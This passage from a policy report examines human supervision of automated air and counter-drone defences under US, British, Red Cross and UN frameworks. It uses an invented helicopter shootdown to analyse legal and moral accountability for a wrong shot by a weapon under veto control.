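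Software such as Lattice may also fall outside the Directive, which applies only to weapon systems. Whether Lattice is covered depends largely on whether the Pentagon treats it as part of the weapon it directs. If a sensor network wrongly labels an aircraft hostile and a separate interceptor attacks it, tests of the interceptor alone would not have caught the error. This is a practical reason for CSIS's proposal to count such software as a weapon system.

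### How far does "local defense" reach?

Many supervised air defences need no senior review. The Directive exempts those that choose and attack "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", provided the system is protecting a base with people in it or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle.

"Materiel" means equipment, so a weapon that picks out individual soldiers does not qualify. Crewed aircraft are a less clear case, because a missile aimed at a jet also kills its pilot. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, saw the same problem with tanks and told Breaking Defense there was "a lot of vagueness". The outlet gives Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode as examples of exempt weapons, and both can destroy crewed aircraft.

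The 2023 revision extended the exemption to networked defences whose weapons are not at the base they protect. Under the glossary, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to intervene even after a failure, and the listed causes of failure include jamming and degraded communications. A weapon that keeps choosing targets after jamming has cut off its only supervisor therefore seems not to qualify for the exemption. Breaking Defense, however, reads the revision as allowing a weapon to fire after its network fails, even if no supervisor is on site.

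The Directive does not define "local", so it is unclear whether the exemption covers an interceptor that can fly far from the base and circle there. On one reading, "local" refers to what the weapon protects. A Roadrunner that destroys a drone 30 km away is still defending the base, and the 2023 wording allows the launch box to be somewhere else. Patriot can also reach well beyond the site it defends. On this reading, range alone does not rule out the exemption.

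The rest of the sentence is more restrictive, covering only "attempted" attacks that are time-critical or come in large numbers. A propeller drone 50 km away, flying at 50 m/s, needs more than 15 minutes to come within 3 km of the base. The operator has time to check a single drone at that distance, so the reason for the exemption does not apply. It does apply to 200 drones at the same distance. An interceptor on patrol, with standing permission to attack whatever enters its area, fits the exemption least, because it receives that permission before anyone has attempted an attack.

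The most sensible reading is therefore that the exemption for local defence covers a Roadrunner launched against an incoming raid, but not one sent out to search for targets. The exemption depends on intended use, so the same aircraft could be exempt in one role and need senior approval in another. Combatant commanders may not move a weapon into a non-exempt role without that approval.

A separate, broader exemption covers supervised weapons that attack equipment while "defending" uncrewed vehicles or vessels. It is not limited to local defence or urgent attacks. Kallenborn warned that in enemy territory almost any weapon could count as defending the machine that carries it. Interceptors escorting a drone boat along a hostile coast, for example, could avoid senior review.

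Roadrunner-M may never undergo the review. If it can attack only after a person approves, the Directive treats it as semi-autonomous and exempts it. If it also has an automatic mode, a buyer within the Pentagon could rely on the exemption for local defence. Officials must document that an autonomous weapon is exempt, but the Directive does not require them to publish the document.

### Washington's changes in 2026

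In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what US forces attack. It did not announce the change, which Bloomberg revealed in June. A chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, the human's role changes from consent to veto. The doctrine adds that faster warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

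The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The chapter is a forecast, so it does not authorize any battery to switch modes. It matters because official doctrine now describes human monitoring as the likely next step.

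A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The reply concerns current practice and the chapter concerns the future, so both can be true. But Phalanx already selects targets in automatic mode. The official may not count its older software as AI, or may regard switching the gun on as the critical decision. Without definitions of "AI" and "critical operational decisions", the reply does not establish that a person approves every shot.

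On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. It gives the defence secretary 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, followed by annual reviews. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as well as rigorous testing. The updated directive must also respect the chain of command.

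The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A veto fits that definition, and a correction after the first wrongful shot might too, since the definition sets no deadline for acting. If the revised Directive adopted this wording and nothing stronger, it would require weaker control than the present rule on ending attacks before the damage becomes unacceptable.

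Another clause requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without official knowledge and approval. With software such as Lattice, the armed forces would therefore keep the power to stop or alter a weapon. The clause followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company that said the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

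The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The system would have to give them enough information to monitor it, and it would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

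The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Researchers could then start counting the errors that crews catch as well as those that end in a crash. But the draft would not require approval for each attack, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It relies heavily on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, although this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee draft is not law, and the House would also have to agree to it.

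Two days after the committee finished, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. Among other things, he asked how the revised Directive would prevent friendly fire, what protections exist for civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether the Pentagon briefs those countries about autonomous weapons on their territory.

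One of Gallego's concerns was that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded system into killing allied troops or local civilians, and that the host government might then expel US forces. Air defence seems especially vulnerable to such manipulation, because an attacker can see where friendly aircraft fly and send drones among them. Average accuracy in tests would be a poor guide to how the software performs against an enemy searching for cases in which it fails.

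The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised Directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 Directive remains the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so even a published revision might not contain every new rule.

While that revision remained out of public view, Hegseth made counter-drone weapons easier to approve. The memo he signed on 28 September calls for legal reviews within ten days of lawyers receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the weapon. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation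 and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

Ten days may be enough to review a jammer that another service has already examined, but it is a short time to review software whose behaviour depends on local air traffic. Lawyers can presumably ask for test results before the ten days begin. The ban on repeated safety reviews also needs a clear definition of a material change. Switching an interceptor from requiring human consent to allowing a human veto ought to count, even if it only involves changing a setting.

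The signed explanations could also tilt decisions toward approval, because the reported terms require officials to justify refusing a weapon but not approving one. A refusal will look worse if the base then suffers a drone attack. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, includes the Pentagon's statement that the memo leaves existing rules on operational use unchanged. The memo therefore speeds up the arrival of weapons without giving crews wider permission to fire.

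Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it removed references to a deputy general counsel who would have coordinated legal support. Completed reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. There was no reported change to the ten-day limit.

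Staffing may limit what any of these reviews can achieve. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for a report it published on 14 October. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment. The division that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

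Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring still matter because the Directive relies on monitoring after fielding to catch changes in a weapon's surroundings. For example, an air defence battery that was safe in a desert may need new tests when it moves next to an airport.

On 30 September Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for uncrewed weapons under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first operating capability. The mission statement quoted in the article is about building uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply and does not mention how people should supervise them.

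The command does not exist yet. The president could create it under existing law, according to the National Law Review, but its commander would need Senate confirmation, and special powers over budgets and purchasing might require legislation. The Senate committee's draft includes a similar command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* indicates that support in Congress is uncertain. Such a command could enforce common training and settings for supervised weapons, but it could also come to measure success mainly by how many weapons it fields.

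### Britain's "context-appropriate" involvement

Britain's position is close to the American one. Its 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The government also said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

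The 2022 policy is more permissive than the minister's 2014 statement to Parliament that a human must authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. An officer could satisfy the newer requirement by choosing when and where the gun operates. The newer wording describes automatic air defence more accurately, but it makes the promise about "fully autonomous" weapons harder to check. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined.

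Britain has no separate standard for weapons that attack objects. A gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that finds and attacks soldiers both need human involvement suited to the context. In practice that should allow far more automation for the gun, because its targets carry no people and there is little time to respond, but the policy leaves that conclusion to the officials who apply it.

### The Red Cross's limits

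The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed more specific rules in 2021. It considers a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target, even if a person can veto the attack. The person who activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, or when and where.

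The Red Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately understand or predict. It also wants a ban on those that target people. For the remainder it proposes limits:

- Governments could restrict targets to objects that are military by nature.
- They should limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many attacks it can make.
- They could confine its use to places without civilians.
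- People must supervise it and be able to intervene and switch it off in time.

Missile and drone defence can pass these tests more easily than most autonomous weapons. An attacking missile is military by nature and carries nobody on board. A Phalanx gun switched on for one attack on open water comes close to what the Red Cross would allow, but the same gun beside a busy airport does not, even though it is still built to attack objects rather than people.

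The distinction between attacking objects and attacking people does not settle how much automation is acceptable against crewed aircraft, because a fighter is a military object with a person inside. The limits on place and time do more than that distinction to protect a friendly pilot or an airliner. They would also restrict loitering interceptors more than guns, because the interceptors cover a larger area for longer.

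The proposal is more useful to an inspector than either general standard because a limit of ten minutes within a marked zone is easy to verify. It has a drawback in a long raid over a city, where civilians are always present and the attackers may keep coming all night. A defender following the strictest version there would have to return to requiring operators' consent, which needs more operators or lets more drones through.

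### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group was to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as his target for a binding treaty.

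The group's draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and would regulate the rest, an approach many governments favour. For the weapons it would regulate, the draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the terms preferred by each camp. The compromise made the text easier to support but did not settle what a person must do before each attack.

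Air defence is one reason governments have struggled to agree on definitions. The talks concern "lethal" autonomous weapons, and governments have disagreed over whether to include systems that attack only objects. A broad definition covers Phalanx and Patriot, which many armed forces will not give up, while a narrow one could let governments exempt a dangerous weapon by calling it defensive. Regulating air defence without banning it would avoid both problems, provided that the rules limit where and when the systems can be used.

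In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons. Russia voted against. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single government could block a treaty mandate at the review conference. The General Assembly can start negotiations by a vote, but a treaty would not bind the main military powers, which own most of these weapons, unless they joined it.

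| Position | Approval for each attack? | Defence against missiles and drones |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive | not required | supervised local defence needs no senior review |
| Britain | not required | no separate rule, involvement must suit the context |
| Red Cross | not required | allowed within limits on targets, time, area and setting |
| UN experts' draft | not required | governments disagree on whether the rules should cover it |

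Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon, and for foreign sales it refers officials to existing export procedures. If Kuwait completes its purchase of Roadrunner-M, Kuwaiti commanders will decide how their operators supervise it, within the law of war. To ensure that a person approves each attack, Washington would have to make that a condition of the sale or have Anduril deliver the interceptors without an automatic mode.

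## Who answers for a wrong shot

The rules on human judgement mostly apply before a weapon fires. After a wrong shot, there are four ways to hold someone responsible. A court can convict a person of a crime, an armed force can discipline its own members, one state can demand reparation from another, and victims can claim compensation from a government or a manufacturer. Each requires different proof, so a government or manufacturer may have to pay even if no one is convicted.

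### The helicopter

In an invented wartime case, a US base in an allied country faces drone raids every night. Its defences include a jet interceptor that can return and land. The interceptor is under veto control, so it attacks any track that the software labels as a drone unless the supervisor stops it.

At 2 a.m. a medical helicopter with four people on board flies low towards a hospital, and the software labels it a drone. Hills have hidden it until now, so the supervisor, who is already watching eight other tracks, has only 20 seconds to act. There is still time to recall the interceptor when it sends back a thermal picture showing a rotor, but the supervisor is looking at another track. The interceptor destroys the helicopter and kills everyone on board.

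Several earlier decisions made this possible:

| Who | What they did | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base commander | chose veto mode and drew the firing zone | the software had mislabelled 1 in 100 helicopters in tests | a later update had made this worse |
| Author of the rules of engagement | allowed automatic fire at drones at night | civil flights needed clearance | hospital flights were exempt |
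| Supervisor | did not veto the attack | the symbol meant "drone" | a medical flight was due |
| Tester | approved the previous version of the software | that version's error rate | the supplier had since changed the software |
| Software supplier | sent an update two weeks before the accident | its own trials had mislabelled 4 in 100 helicopters | the base let the software fire without approval |

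Air traffic control had told headquarters about the flight, but nobody passed the message to the battery.

About ten medical flights cross the zone each month. The software would mislabel one roughly every ten months at the tested error rate, and one every two and a half months after the update. Nobody worked this out, because the commander had the old error rate, the supplier had the new one, and only air traffic control knew the number of flights.

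### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) explains that the person must have acted wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly. People are reckless if they realise that harm may follow and accept that possibility; ordinary carelessness is not enough. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that intent, knowledge or recklessness is harder to prove when a machine behaves unpredictably.

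On these facts, a prosecutor would probably fail to convict anyone. The supervisor overlooked one track while watching others. The commander accepted a known error rate but expected a warning about civil flights. The supplier's silence about its trials looks worse, but its engineers did not know that any customer let the software fire by itself. National courts may have more options, since many countries also punish grossly negligent killing.

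Blame would be easier to assign in some cases. Crootof gives the example of someone who recklessly uses a weapon in a city although it cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. A commander who sees an unlawful attack coming and lets it continue could also be guilty.

Military superiors can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime. This doctrine, known as command responsibility, does not apply here because software cannot commit a crime and the supervisor did not commit one. The doctrine also requires that the superior knew of the danger or had reason to know. For the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reason to know meant having information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and Crootof finds it unclear what would count as such a warning for an autonomous weapon.

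Suppose the software had labelled another helicopter as a drone a week earlier, and the supervisor had stopped the attack. If the commander read the report of this near miss and changed nothing, a prosecutor could argue that the commander had recklessly accepted the risk of a second attack.

### Discipline, reparation and compensation

Armed forces can punish carelessness that is not a war crime. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that this kind of administrative accountability is important and overlooked. An investigator would typically have to show that a person had a duty and neglected it.

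When nobody approved the attack, the investigator must decide what a competent supervisor could have done. With nine tracks and 20 seconds, the supervisor had just over two seconds for each, so missing one is weak evidence of neglect. The case is stronger against whoever failed to pass on the flight message, or whoever installed the update without a new test. But the armed force investigates itself, and the families may never learn the result. Military discipline also does not normally apply to the supplier's engineers.

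State responsibility does not depend on any one person's guilt. The helicopter's country would have to show that the United States committed the act and that the act broke international law. Attribution is simple even though nobody approved the shot, because states answer for their armed forces, and Crootof would attribute an autonomous weapon's actions to the state that fields it.

Proving a breach is harder. The law of war protects medical aircraft, but an attacker who makes a reasonable mistake may not have broken it. The argument would probably be about precautions, such as whether headquarters should have passed on the message. If there was a breach, the United States would owe full reparation, which usually means money when people have died.

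Finding a court is another obstacle. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states consent. According to Crootof, 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in advance in 2016, and the United States, Russia, China and France had not. An ally that depends on American protection may also prefer not to sue.

Families who sue for negligence usually have to prove that the defendant owed the victims a duty of care and caused the deaths by breaching it. Against a manufacturer, they can try to show that the product was defective or that the company failed to warn of a danger. Since nobody approved the attack, their lawyers would focus on the software, and the supplier's unreported tests would be their best evidence.

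### The same shot with approval

If the interceptor had needed the supervisor's consent to attack, it would not have received it, because the supervisor never looked at the helicopter's track. The interceptor would have flown home, and the helicopter would have reached the hospital.

The accident can still happen, but only if the supervisor approves the attack. Suppose the update and the missing message are the same as before, and the supervisor glances at the symbol, ignores the thermal picture and presses the button.

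| Kind of accountability | Under veto | Under consent |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | unlikely, unless somebody ignored a warning | still unlikely, because the supervisor meant to hit a drone |
| Military discipline | depends on whether the supervisor had a fair chance to stop the attack | easier, because the supervisor approved it without checking the picture |
| State responsibility | the United States answers for the battery | no change |
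| Compensation | the claim centres on the software and its update | the supplier can argue that the supervisor caused the deaths |

The approval gives investigators a name, but the supervisor may still not be the person most at fault.

Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, argues for keeping a person in that position. His October essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching, so he authorised his platoon to fire. They fired at the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

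Ramos thinks that software which flagged contradictions might have prevented this mistake, and he doesn't argue that people make fewer mistakes than machines. He objects to letting the machine decide because it calculates probabilities and cannot judge what people intend in a confused situation. He limits the argument to close combat on the ground, and accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean or structured airspace.

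Much of air defence falls within that exception, but a helicopter flying low near a town fits it badly. Ramos's experience is stronger evidence for having someone who takes responsibility than for having someone who decides well. He could take responsibility because he knew what he had authorised and why, but a supervisor who never saw the track could not honestly do so.

### The responsibility gap

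A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, although a machine caused it. The philosopher Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used this idea to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagined a robotic aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. His argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be just only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
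2. It is therefore wrong to use a kind of weapon that typically makes this impossible.
3. The programmers are not responsible for a choice that they could neither predict nor control, especially if they warned the buyer of the risk.
4. The commander is not responsible for a target that the machine really chose for itself.
5. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
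6. There is no other suitable candidate, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the minimum respect owed to the people an army kills. Their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the attack and why. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control fully but is too young to blame.

Sparrow's argument may not cover the helicopter. The robot he describes acts for its own reasons, whereas the interceptor's software mistook one object for another. That error resembles an artillery shell landing off target, and Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for stray shells. He also accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for an accident, and objects only to weapons for which this is typical.

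The fourth premise is debatable even for more independent machines. The commander chose the mode, drew the zone and accepted an error rate. People can be responsible for a risk without choosing whom it harms, as the owner of a dangerous dog is. But this argument covers only risks that the commander knew about or should have discovered. Responsibility for the undisclosed risk falls on the supplier and on anyone who installed the update without testing it. Several people therefore share responsibility for the shot at the helicopter, though perhaps none has a large enough share to be convicted.

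An armed force could also require a senior officer to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. The families would then know who was responsible, but accepting responsibility in advance does not establish the intent or recklessness required for a criminal conviction.

Another objection is that the state is responsible regardless of what the machine did. This satisfies the first premise if "somebody" can mean a government. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that personal accountability is also necessary, because punishment deters others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing the guilty condemned, and helps to avoid blaming a whole nation. These are good reasons to punish reckless people, but weaker reasons to look for a culprit when nobody was reckless. Crootof argues that nobody should face criminal liability in that case.

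Other critics dispute Sparrow's view of the machine. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) finds it incoherent to imagine a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could themselves deserve blame. Neither argument would help the families of those aboard the helicopter, because today's classification software cannot plausibly be punished.

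Sparrow says human approval avoids the problem for now. But he adds that a version of it arises when a pilot relies on software to tell friend from foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the software misidentifies a target. The supervisor who approved the attack on the helicopter is in the same position.

### The moral crumple zone

Even when many people contributed to an accident, one person may get the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person nearest to the machine takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

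One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling-water level, and managers had ignored a recurring blockage for weeks.

Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. The stall warning stopped when the aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. When a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning started again, which could make the correction seem like a mistake.

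Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the software has still formally worked correctly. A veto can have the same effect, because the interceptor's maker could say that its system gave the supervisor 20 seconds, as designed.

Operators are not always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, software errors caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the machine. Its operators had no sign of the fault except patients' complaints of pain, and investigators had worked for months before the accidents became public. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. In her two examples, the operators could also see that something was wrong. The helicopter case would be just as public,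 and the supervisor had a warning on the screen and a button to press.

Veto control makes unfair blame more likely in one respect. Supervisors formally have the power to stop every wrong shot, even those they had no time to examine, so anyone reading the record afterwards will see a missed opportunity. Under consent control, a supervisor who lacks time can let the request lapse. But approving a wrong shot looks worse than failing to veto one, so a supervisor who does approve one is easier to blame.

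Blame has varied in real accidents. After a Patriot battery destroyed an American jet in 2003, an Army board recommended reprimanding the director who had failed to stop the attack. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the Pentagon found that the ship's Aegis system had performed as designed. That finding protected the technology, as Elish would predict, but Crootof notes that the Navy never publicly punished anyone.

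An armed force can reduce the risk by assigning responsibility beforehand. The order to switch on veto mode could state how many tracks one supervisor may watch and how many seconds each veto needs. If a raid exceeds those limits, the commander who keeps the mode on would answer for any shot the supervisor could not review.

### Why families rarely win in US courts

Relatives of the people killed on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis. One 1989 case, listed by Leagle, had 12 defence contractors as defendants. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of claims against both the government and the manufacturers.

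The majority did not think that military decisions were beyond the reach of judges. The families wanted only money, and courts had reviewed wartime decisions before. But nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives consent for many kinds of negligence claim, with an exception for combat "during time of war". The court held that this exception covers undeclared wars, including the naval fighting with Iran in the 1980s. It gave three reasons for having the exception:

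- Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make troops overcautious in combat.
- War harms countless innocent people, so it would make little sense to compensate only the victims of negligence.
- Few Americans would want to punish service members for harm that they caused while defending their own lives.

The court added that the government would have been immune even if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately. So whether a person approved the shot or failed to veto it makes no difference to a claim against the government.

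Companies do not share this immunity, so the court blocked the claims against the makers of Aegis on other grounds. It held that neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of reasonable care to people the military directs force against in combat. Letting the families sue the makers would have created the duty that Congress meant to exclude.

This reasoning is less convincing for the supplier in the helicopter case. Fear of a lawsuit might make a captain hesitate under fire, but it would only make an engineer test an update more carefully. A defender of the rule could reply that companies would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government, or stop making such weapons.

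The court also stressed that Flight 655 had left a joint civilian and military airport, had flown near a combat zone and had not identified itself to the ship. The families of people in an allied hospital helicopter would have a more sympathetic case, but their claim against the government would probably still fail because the exception covers any claim that arises from combat.

Contractors have another defence, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It protects a company that meets three conditions:

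- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The company warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The supplier in the helicopter case would fail the last condition, because it kept quiet about its trials. Under *Koohi* it might still avoid liability, since a company that owes the victims no duty of care cannot breach one. That result is hard to defend, because the rule would protect a supplier that hid a danger from both the armed forces and the public.

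Some judges might not follow *Koohi*. *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes significant disagreement among courts about how far the combat exception protects companies. The law may have changed since that report.

Families sometimes get money without winning in court. Iran took the Flight 655 case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million, or about $213,000 for each of the 290 dead, without admitting fault. Crootof reports that the United States paid about $32 million to civilian victims in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. Agreements between allies can provide another way to claim for harm done by foreign troops. But voluntary payments depend on whether the government that caused the harm chooses to pay.

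### War torts

Crootof wants to make such payments a legal duty. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can seek compensation, and she uses "war torts" to mean serious violations of the law of war for which a state must answer. She proposes strict liability for autonomous weapons, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The state could reduce or avoid payment by showing that the victims had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

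Crootof argues that fault is too hard to trace through software, manufacturing and command decisions, and that these weapons remain dangerous even when people handle them carefully. Under a negligence rule, a state that takes reasonable care pays nothing, however often it uses the weapon. Strict liability gives it a reason to use the weapon less often as well as more carefully. She suggests that a treaty could create a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could sue for victims when their own governments would not.

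In the helicopter case, strict liability would remove most of the dispute over what each person knew. The families could recover money without access to the supplier's trials or proof of what the supervisor was thinking. But if the shot was a reasonable mistake, it may not have been a violation, so the 2016 definition might not cover it. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), a later article with the same title, addresses this gap. It points out that nobody is liable under present law for lawful, unintended civilian harm, and it extends the proposal beyond autonomous weapons.

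States may refuse to accept a new system of liability. Crootof acknowledges that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage, and few have come into force. She expects autonomous weapons to be different because a disaster would bring demands for punishment, and governments would rather pay than see criminal law expand. Flight 655 is a reason to doubt this, since 290 people died and no new system of liability followed. Her claim that states object less to paying than to accepting moral blame is more persuasive, because the United States offered money soon after that shootdown.

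Payments may also be too small to change behaviour. At the average paid per death for Flight 655, compensation for the four deaths in the helicopter would be about $850,000, the price of three or four interceptors at $250,000 each. A rich country could treat that as a running cost. A tribunal could award more, but the same problem would remain if a defence budget could easily absorb the amount.

Strict liability that covered only autonomous weapons would create a loophole too. A state could add an "approve" button, have supervisors press it for every target, and argue that a person had selected each one. The risk to helicopters would hardly change, but victims might have to prove fault again. The 2022 proposal would give states less reason to relabel a weapon, because their duty to pay would cover other weapons as well.

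### What a log can prove

Automatic records could make all four kinds of accountability easier to apply. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) argues that manufacturers can help legal reviewers by building in traceable records and limits on what the software may do. The article covers uncrewed combat aircraft, including Anduril's Fury, but not Roadrunner. It calls their design "human-on-the-loop", but says the software only proposes lethal force, which is closer to requiring human consent than to allowing a human veto.

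In a February 2026 test, Fury switched in flight between Anduril's Lattice and Shield AI's rival program, Hivemind. After an accident, investigators would need to know which program was in control at each moment. Hivemind also has independent monitors that keep the software within preset limits and produce records for reviewers. On an interceptor, similar monitors could enforce the boundary of the firing zone and record any attempt to cross it.

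For the helicopter, a useful log would contain:

- the software version, when somebody installed it and which tests it had passed
- the mode and firing zone, with the name of the officer who set them
- the label on the track and the sensor data behind it
- the time of each alert and the last moment at which a recall would have worked
- every command from the supervisor and every message from air traffic control

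With these records, investigators could find the untested update and the undelivered message within hours. They could also check whether the supervisor really had 20 seconds. If the alert appeared only three seconds before the last chance to recall the interceptor, it would be unfair to blame the supervisor for missing that chance.

A log would record that the supervisor did not veto the shot, but not why. The record would look the same if the supervisor had mistaken the helicopter for a drone, trusted the label without checking, watched another track or fallen asleep. An eye tracker could show whether the supervisor looked at the picture, but not whether they understood it. Making supervisors press a button to confirm that they have checked a track does not prove that they checked it.

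Logs can also make a moral crumple zone more likely. The console records the supervisor's actions second by second, while the commander may have chosen the mode in a meeting without minutes. DiNapoli says talk of "the loop" hides earlier decisions, and a log that covers only the console would do the same. Investigators also need the signed orders, test reports and supplier's release notes.

The families may never see any of this if the armed forces classify the log or the supplier claims trade secrecy. The Lieber Institute article warns about limited transparency, automation bias and proprietary software that is hard to check fully.

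Exercises with deliberately mislabelled aircraft give better evidence about attention. If trained supervisors with nine tracks to watch and 20 seconds to respond caught only 3 of 20 such errors, that would be good evidence that the supervisor on duty during the wrong shot had not been unusually careless. It would also be evidence against a commander who had seen the result and still left the interceptor in veto mode.
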